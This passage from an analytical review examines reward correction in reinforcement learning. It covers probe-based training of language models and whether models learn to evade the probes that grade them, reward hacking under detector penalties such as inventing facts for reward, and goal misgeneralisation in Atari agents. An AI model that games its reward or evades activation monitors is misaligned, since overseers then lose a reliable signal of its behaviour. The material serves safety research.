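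The researchers' second reply is that they constrain the text with checks for readability and specificity and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. But they replaced the reference with the current model every 192 steps, so after step 192 of the 360-step run, the penalty no longer tied the model to the original Gemma.

The third is a test in which the researchers used the grading probes to pick the best of 32 repairs, reading activations first from the original model and then from the trained one. The chosen repairs dealt with the error 55.5% of the time using the original model's activations and 55.3% using the trained model's. The probes therefore still work on the trained model, which is useful for monitoring. But training never rewarded the model for changing its own activations, so this test was easier than the one needed to answer the objection.

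Gemini's grades are better evidence, because an outside grader should have seen little improvement if the model had only learned to score well on the probes. Instead, the share of repairs that Gemini graded as successful rose from 17% to 52%. This doesn't rule out errors that Gemini shares with the probes. Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe, but concede that further optimisation might change that. Goodfire calls the result a first data point.

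### Other attempts to train on detectors

An earlier experiment gives some support to using a frozen copy. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They used a probe to pick the least and most toxic reply to each comment, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The probe scored the replies before training began, so here too training could not affect the readings.

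The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe still separated toxic from harmless text very well, with an AUC of 0.977. (AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.) In a second method, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to imitate toxic comments while directly adjusting its activations to lower the probe's score. The share of toxic replies still rose from 22% to 35%, compared with 38% after the same training without the probe. The probe's AUC ended at 0.942 to 0.958 with the adjustment and 0.974 without it. The lower AUC is consistent with Goodfire's argument, but the difference is small, and each result comes from a single run tested on 100 prompts.

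In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks with a known loophole and penalised it whenever a detector fired. On a coding task, simple versions of this penalty gave limited protection, and most runs still ended in reward hacking. A detector's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy and randomly placed errors did as well as or better than real ones of equal or higher accuracy. The high accuracy of Goodfire's probes at the start of training therefore doesn't by itself answer the objection.

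Better-designed penalties reduced reward hacking, including on a task where the model writes short biographies and can gain reward by inventing facts. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) also reports that training reliably produced honest policies when the detector penalty and the penalty for drift were both large enough.

None of this work repeats Goodfire's experiment, and the incentives differ. In the biography task, part of the reward depended on the number of facts, so the model could increase its reward by inventing them. Goodfire's model got no reward for a false claim as such, which may be one reason the probes kept working. Combining the probe reward with rewards for long or confident answers would create incentives more like those in Wong and colleagues' work. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) does combine rewards, in a system that looks up documents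 before answering. A frozen detector estimates the risk of hallucination from the model's internal attention patterns, and the system subtracts a penalty for that risk from a score for matching a reference answer. The reference answer provides a second check on accuracy during training, which Goodfire's long answers don't have.

Running Goodfire's method well past 360 steps would test the objection more directly. A grader other than Gemini could check a sample of repairs at regular intervals. If the probe scores kept rising after those grades levelled off, the model would be learning to raise its probe scores without improving its repairs.

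## Whether the corrections hold when the situation or the concepts change

A correction can fail without any further training, because the agent meets a situation that its designers didn't train it on. This can happen in three ways, and each needs its own test:

- The agent's behaviour may not survive the change. A *Pong* player that returns every ball may stop doing so when its opponent moves differently. A designer can check by leaving the agent as it is and changing the game.
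- A concept may no longer mean the same thing. If the extractor takes a tree for the skier, the "distance from the skier to the flag" becomes the distance from a tree to a flag. A designer can check by comparing the extractor's output with the true positions.
- The correction may not suit another task. The *Kangaroo* reward pays for walking right on the bottom floor, even in a level where the ladder is on the left. A designer can check by training a new agent on the new task with the old reward.

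### Two goals with the same reward

Suppose one policy pursues the goal the designer meant and another pursues a different goal, but both earn the same reward in every training situation. Which one the agent learns then depends on things other than the reward, such as its network, the learning algorithm and what it happens to try first.

Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation with a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. In 2016, Amin and Singh gave two reasons why an observer may fail to identify the reward. Some rewards, such as a reward and its double, lead to the same behaviour everywhere, so no experiment could distinguish them. Others lead to the same behaviour only in the situations the observer has seen, so the observer could distinguish them in a new situation. Goal misgeneralisation can arise in the second way, when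 the intended and learned goals lead to different behaviour only in situations that come after training.

A concept reward can have the same problem, however readable it is. If the reward is based on "distance to the ball", the agent still receives only a number, and it may get nearly the same number by staying close to something else.

### How close the tie is in *Pong*

In *Pong*, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of ρ = 0.996. Assume that both heights have the same mean and the same standard deviation σ, and that the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 156 pixels. Then σ is 156/√12 = 45 pixels, and the gap between the ball and the opponent has a standard deviation of

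√(2σ²(1 − ρ)) = 45 × √0.008 ≈ 4 pixels

A paddle is 16 pixels high, so one centred on the opponent's height reaches 8 pixels, or two standard deviations, above and below it. If the gaps between the opponent's height and the ball's are roughly normally distributed, the paddle covers the ball's height about 95% of the time. This estimate is rough because the correlation comes from random play and includes frames in which the ball is far from the player.

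Now add the penalty of 0.01 per pixel between the player's paddle and the ball.

| What the paddle follows | Average gap to the ball | Concept reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| the ball | 0 | 0 |
| the opponent | 3.2 | −0.032 |
| neither (random heights) | 52 | −0.52 |

An agent that starts at random heights can gain at most 0.52 per step. Following the opponent gains 0.49, or 94% of the maximum. A larger weight would multiply every reward in the table by the same factor, so the share would stay at 94%.

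The tie isn't exact, though. Over 60 steps, the agent that follows the opponent loses about 1.9 before discounting, which is more than a point is worth. With enough training it should switch to the ball, but training may stop before it does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar argument about levels where two goals conflict, but their conflicts are large and rare, whereas this one is small and present on almost every step.

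Changing the shape of the reward would do more than changing its weight. Suppose the agent earned a bonus only when its paddle was within 1 pixel of the ball's height. An agent that followed the ball perfectly would earn it on every step, while one that followed the opponent would earn it about 20% of the time. An agent early in training would rarely earn it, so the designer might start with the distance penalty and switch to the bonus later.

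### Ways to break the tie

Pruning the opponent hides one of the two things the agent could follow, leaving only the other, and this worked in the original *Pong* trial. Changing the training situations can also settle which one the agent follows, and it keeps the opponent visible so that the agent can still learn to aim away from it.

Delfosse and colleagues tried this in *HackAtari* with a "lazy" opponent that stands still after returning the ball. The opponent's vertical position then doesn't reliably predict where the ball is going as it approaches the player. Ordinary networks trained on the normal game scored 16.0 there and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Networks trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1 against it. The comparison doesn't include this second group's scores in the normal game, so we can't tell from it whether they learned a rule that works in both.

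Agents can also fail to learn when they are trained on a changed version of a game. In a version of *Kangaroo* without monkeys or coconuts, the way to the joey is safe. People who had practised on the normal game raised their average score from 2,344 to 12,200 on this version, but the networks scored 0, even when they had trained on it. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the agents never received a reward for reaching the end of the level, so training had nothing to reinforce.

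A concept reward is still worth keeping because removing the monkeys stops the agent from earning points by punching them but doesn't help it find the way up. A reward for progress along the route would. The two methods could also work together in *Pong*. Suppose the lazy opponent is on average 30 pixels from the ball's height while the ball approaches the player. An agent that follows the opponent then loses 0.30 per step instead of 0.03, which gives it a much larger difference to learn from, even before it misses the ball.

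### Simpler games, lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how agents behave in changed Atari games, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They took agents trained only on the original versions of 17 games and tested them on 32 variations. Most variations were meant to be no harder than the original, because a lower score on a harder game might only reflect the difficulty.

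To check this, about 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. Average scores were higher on the variation in 13 games and lower in *Bank Heist* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

The next table shows some results for agents that take pixels as input. PPO and IMPALA are learning algorithms, and PPO also trained the SCoBots. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results.

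| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: lazy opponent | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| *Seaquest*: no enemies | 1,836 | 0 | 951 | 0 |
| *Freeway*: all cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| *Boxing*: player coloured red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| *Breakout*: player and ball coloured red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
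| *Space Invaders*: shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 |

IMPALA lost only 3 points in *Pong*, although it had trained on the same game and could also have learned to follow the opponent. This fits the identification argument that when the reward is consistent with two goals, other features of the training determine which one the agent learns. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting experience and updating its policy made it more robust, but they didn't test this, and they ran IMPALA with different software from the other agents. In a version of *Boxing* where the fighters swap places, IMPALA's score and confidence interval are identical to those for the original game, so it's worth checking that the change took effect.

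The *Kangaroo* result suggests that the game rewards fighting more than rescuing the joey, a question the SCoBots trial left open. The PPO agents scored 13,525 with monkeys and nothing without them, so they had apparently learned to fight and not to climb. The SCoBots that climbed, with the researchers' advice, averaged 4,050. The extra reward in that trial was therefore probably a correction and not just guidance. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the PPO agents trained for 200 million frames and the SCoBots for only 20 million, so the climbers might have scored more with longer training.

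A fall in score doesn't always mean that an agent has learned a shortcut. Removing the enemies in *Seaquest* also removes the points for shooting them, so an agent may score less while playing just as it did before. The *Bank Heist* variation is hard to call a simplification, even if robberies earn more points, because it adds police cars that constantly chase the player. All five kinds of pixel agent tested on it scored 0.

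A better test would also measure how well the agent pursues the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in a maze where a mouse should find the cheese but may learn to look for a dish instead. They trained the mouse without any reward for the dish, then checked how often it reached the dish when the two were apart. Where the mouse failed to get the cheese, it generally still got to the dish, so it could navigate the maze but had learned the wrong goal. The equivalent in *Pong* would be to record how closely the player's paddle follows the lazy opponent's.

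### Agents that work with objects

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels. One kind, trained for 40 million frames, sees only the objects' silhouettes, without colour or background.

| Game | Pixel agent (PPO) | Silhouette agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*, original | 99 | 96 |
| *Boxing*, player coloured red | −1 | 96 |
| *Boxing*, fighters' positions swapped | 57 | −65 |
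| *Breakout*, original | 391 | 259 |
| *Breakout*, player and ball coloured red | 4 | 256 |
| *Freeway*, original | 31 | 33 |
| *Freeway*, all cars stopped | 8 | 0 |

Changing the colours hardly affected the silhouette agent, since its input contains no colour. But the agent did worse than the pixel agent when the fighters swapped places, and it never got across a road of stationary cars. Pruning colour, or anything else, from the input protects an agent only against shortcuts that use what was removed.

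SCoBots with decision trees lost an average of 20% of their normalised score, the smallest loss of any agent in the study, and they lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games used for the human comparison. But all the object-based agents did much worse in most games where the change affected gameplay. The percentages are relative to each agent's own original score, so an agent that never played very well can still show a small loss.

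Blüml and colleagues don't describe any of the agents in their study as having a corrected reward. They got the SCoBots from the original developers, but don't report whether these agents had received any advice. The study is therefore evidence that readable concepts alone don't prevent shortcuts, but it leaves open whether agents with a corrected reward would do better.

Testing the existing *Kangaroo* agents could help answer this without new training. If the advised SCoBots still reached the joey with the monkeys removed, they would have learned a route that doesn't depend on fighting. *HackAtari* also has a version that starts the kangaroo on a random floor, and testing the agents there would show whether they can join the route partway.

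### Errors in the concepts

The SCoBots trials used almost perfect object positions, but positions extracted from a robot's camera images would be less reliable. If the agent and the reward use the same extractor, an extraction error affects both what the agent observes and the reward it receives.

Delfosse and colleagues tested the first of these effects by simulating a weaker extractor. It missed objects 5% of the time and added random errors to their positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. They trained the neural-network versions of SCoBots on its output, and scores were noticeably worse only in *Kangaroo*.

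One possible reason is that *Kangaroo* has many objects. If the extractor has an independent 5% chance of missing each object, it finds all three objects in *Pong* 86% of the time (0.95³), but it would find all the objects in a scene of 20 only 36% of the time. The agents also trained with these errors and could learn to allow for them, so an extractor that becomes less accurate after training could do more harm.

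Even errors that hardly affect play can weaken a correction. A distance depends on two positions, so if each has an error of 3 pixels, the error in the distance has a standard deviation of √(9 + 9) = 4.2 pixels. This is about as large as the usual gap between the ball and the opponent. With the same penalty of 0.01 per pixel, the rewards in *Pong* become:

| What the paddle follows | True average gap | Average measured gap | Concept reward per step |
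|---|---|---|---|
| the ball | 0 | 3.4 | −0.034 |
| the opponent | 3.2 | 4.7 | −0.047 |

The advantage of following the ball falls from 0.032 per step to 0.013. The errors cancel out on average in the position, but not in the absolute distance, which can't be negative. If the agent is exactly level with the ball, every error makes the measured gap larger and lowers the reward, but if the agent is some way off, many errors make the gap smaller.

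Rewards for progress are less sensitive to this kind of error. In *Kangaroo*, the agent receives a reward equal to its change in position since the previous step. If the extractor places the kangaroo 3 pixels too far along on one step, the reward is 3 too high on that step and 3 too low on the next. Over a whole floor, the errors cancel except for those in the first and last positions. An error about which floor the kangaroo is on would be more serious, because the rewarded direction reverses from one floor to the next and the reward would penalise the agent for walking the right way.

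A missed object can raise or lower the reward, depending on what the program puts in its place. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* describes a system that fills in zeros. Suppose the player's paddle is at a height of 100 and the ball is at 130, so the reward should be −0.30. If the program records the missing distance as zero, the reward rises to 0, as if the paddle were level with the ball. If it records the ball's position as zero, the gap becomes 100 pixels and the reward falls to −1.00. Recording the distance as zero is more dangerous, because an agent could earn more by making the object disappear. For example, a robot rewarded for staying near an object might learn to block its own camera.

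### When the extractor has to learn

*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* replaces the nearly perfect positions with an extractor that learns, without labels, to rebuild each frame from separate objects and a background, using motion to help locate the objects. A clustering algorithm sorts the objects into types, and a simple tracker matches them from one frame to the next.

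The paper compares agents that use this extractor with agents that use the true objects. Each agent first learned a neural-network policy, and a second program then turned that policy into readable rules.

| Game, concepts and policy | True objects | Learned extractor |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong*, pruned concepts, network | 19.0 | 16.8 |
| *Pong*, pruned concepts, rules | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| *Pong*, all concepts, network | 17.4 | 16.8 |
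| *Pong*, all concepts, rules | 4.8 | −7.6 |
| *Boxing*, all concepts, network | 93.0 | 65.0 |
| *Boxing*, all concepts, rules | 91.2 | 51.8 |

These figures are for policy networks with two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, the pruned *Pong* network's score fell from 14.6 with true objects to −1.0 with learned ones. All scores are averages over only five episodes, so small differences mean little.

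The extractor was most accurate in *Boxing*, but the *Boxing* agents lost much more than the best *Pong* agents. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the errors will do, since some errors matter more than others. In *Pong*, the extractor often missed the ball, yet the network with all the concepts still scored 16.8. One explanation is that it followed the opponent's paddle instead. A test with a lazy or hidden opponent could settle this, but the paper doesn't include one. If the explanation is right, a poor extractor would both weaken the reward for following the ball and give the agent another reason to follow something else.

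In *Skiing*, the extractor correctly identified only about four objects in five, and it mistook many trees for the player. Unlike the random errors in the SCoBots test, these errors don't average out over time. An agent rewarded for getting close to the flags could repeatedly receive that reward because a tree mistaken for the player stands near a flag. The researchers judged the extractor unlikely to be good enough for the game and did not train a *Skiing* agent.

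### What "left of" means in each game

Even with perfect positions, a relation such as "left of" may need a different formula in each game. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIL*, give three examples:

- In *Kangaroo*, the player is "left of" a ladder only if both are on the same floor.
- In *Seaquest*, the player can be "left of" a diver at any depth.
- In *Skiing*, the player is "left of" the flags if it is to the left of the midpoint between the two flags ahead.

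GRAIL learns these meanings from play. For each relation, a small network takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects and returns a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder on the same level" turn these numbers into moves. A language model writes the rules and a first version of each relation in code. For "left of ladder" in *Kangaroo*, the code requires the player to be to the left of the ladder and within 8 pixels of it vertically.

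With the setting that learned fastest, training minimises

L_RL + c · (1 − t/T) · L_align

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the agent learns to earn more reward. L_align measures how much the learned relations differ from the language model's code on a 49 × 49 grid of offsets. The constant c sets the strength of this second term, which fades to zero as the current step t approaches the last step T. The code therefore keeps the agent from confusing left with right early in training, but the agent can adapt the relations to the game later.

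Shindo and colleagues first trained agents on enemy-free versions of the games that rewarded only major achievements, such as reaching the joey. In *Skiing*, a less negative score is better.

| Where the relations came from | *Kangaroo* | *Seaquest* | *Skiing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 3,683 | 983 | not tested |
| GPT-4o's code, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 | −5,171 |
| Claude's code, unchanged | 910 | 559 | −5,388 |
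| The game's reward alone | 1,280 | 953 | −5,086 |
| GRAIL, starting from GPT-4o's code | 3,540 | 874 | −5,253 |
| GRAIL, starting from Claude's code | 3,625 | 981 | −5,021 |

GRAIL made a large difference only in *Kangaroo*, where neither the code nor the reward was enough alone. In *Seaquest* and *Skiing*, agents that learned the relations from reward alone did about as well. The averages cover three training runs, and the GRAIL rows show the best of four values of c.

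### When a concept learns from the wrong reward

Shindo and colleagues then froze the relations and trained the rest of the agent on the full games, with enemies. A neural network shared control with the rules and was supposed to take over when an enemy was "close by". A goal means reaching the joey in *Kangaroo* and rescuing all six divers in *Seaquest*.

| Agent | *Kangaroo* score | Goals per episode | *Seaquest* score | Goals per episode |
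|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2,589 | 0.65 | 2,216 | 0 |
| Hand-written relations | 5,925 | 3.48 | 4,706 | 0 |
| GRAIL, from GPT-4o's code | 4,993 | 0.66 | 334 | 1.05 |
| GRAIL, from Claude's code | 8,155 | 0.79 | 868 | 0.87 |

Even when an agent's concepts are readable, its score may not reflect how well it achieves the game's goal. In the simplified *Kangaroo*, both GRAIL agents reached the joey twice per episode. In the full game, the agent with the highest score reached it less than once per episode, while the agent with hand-written relations reached it more than three times. In *Seaquest*, the GRAIL agents scored lowest but were the only ones to rescue the divers.

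The agent's interpretation of "close by" may have contributed to the result in *Kangaroo*. The first stage had no monkeys, so the agent could not have learned from reward there how near a monkey should be before the network takes over. Shindo and colleagues say they froze the relations after that stage, but they also describe "close by enemy" in *Seaquest* adapting to enemies that come from the sides. It isn't clear when the agent learned this. If "close by monkey" covered too large an area, the network would often be in control, and the rules that lead to the joey would have less influence.

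Some of GRAIL's relations also stopped matching their names. In some *Kangaroo* agents, "left of ladder" was true for a ladder on a different floor. "On ladder" was often true near the top platform, even when the ladder was lower down. Shindo and colleagues think the large reward for reaching the top caused this, and report that such errors typically occur when c is too low. But the agents reached more goals as their relations moved away from the language model's code, so a high c has a drawback too.

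A correction written over learned relations can fail if the agent learned those relations from the reward being corrected. Suppose a designer adds a bonus for being "on a ladder" because the game's own reward doesn't get the agent to climb. If the agent learned "on a ladder" from the game's reward, the concept may partly mean "in a place where the game gives high reward", and the bonus will then reinforce the behaviour it was supposed to correct. The concepts used in a correction should therefore come from another source, such as a person's labels or fixed geometry. GRAIL's first stage partly does this, since it removes the enemies and rewards only the main goals.

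### Using a correction for another task

None of these studies tries a correction written for one game in another game. GRAIL's tests with unchanged code come closest. In *Kangaroo*, a language model's definition of "left of ladder" looks reasonable to a reader but led to less than a third of the score that the experts' definition did. In *Skiing*, GPT-4o's unchanged code did nearly as well as the best learned relations. The code probably did worse in *Kangaroo* because the relation there depends on the layout of the floors.

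Weights are also hard to reuse across games. A penalty of 0.01 per pixel is large in *Pong* but would hardly matter in *Kangaroo*, where scores reach the thousands. The sign may have to change too, since approaching the nearest moving object is good when the object is a ball and bad when it is a falling coconut.

Language models raise the same problem, because a probe may respond to more than its name suggests. In one case, using a probe for one formatting habit also suppressed others. Freezing the probe's weights doesn't guarantee that it will respond to the same thing in a new kind of text. For example, before using a flattery penalty in another language, a developer would have to check the probe on labelled answers in that language.

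Even within *Kangaroo*, the reward's fixed zigzag would fail on any level where the ladders don't fit that pattern. A reward for getting closer to the next ladder on the same floor might work on all the levels, but only if the extractor identifies the right ladder, and some of GRAIL's agents got this wrong.
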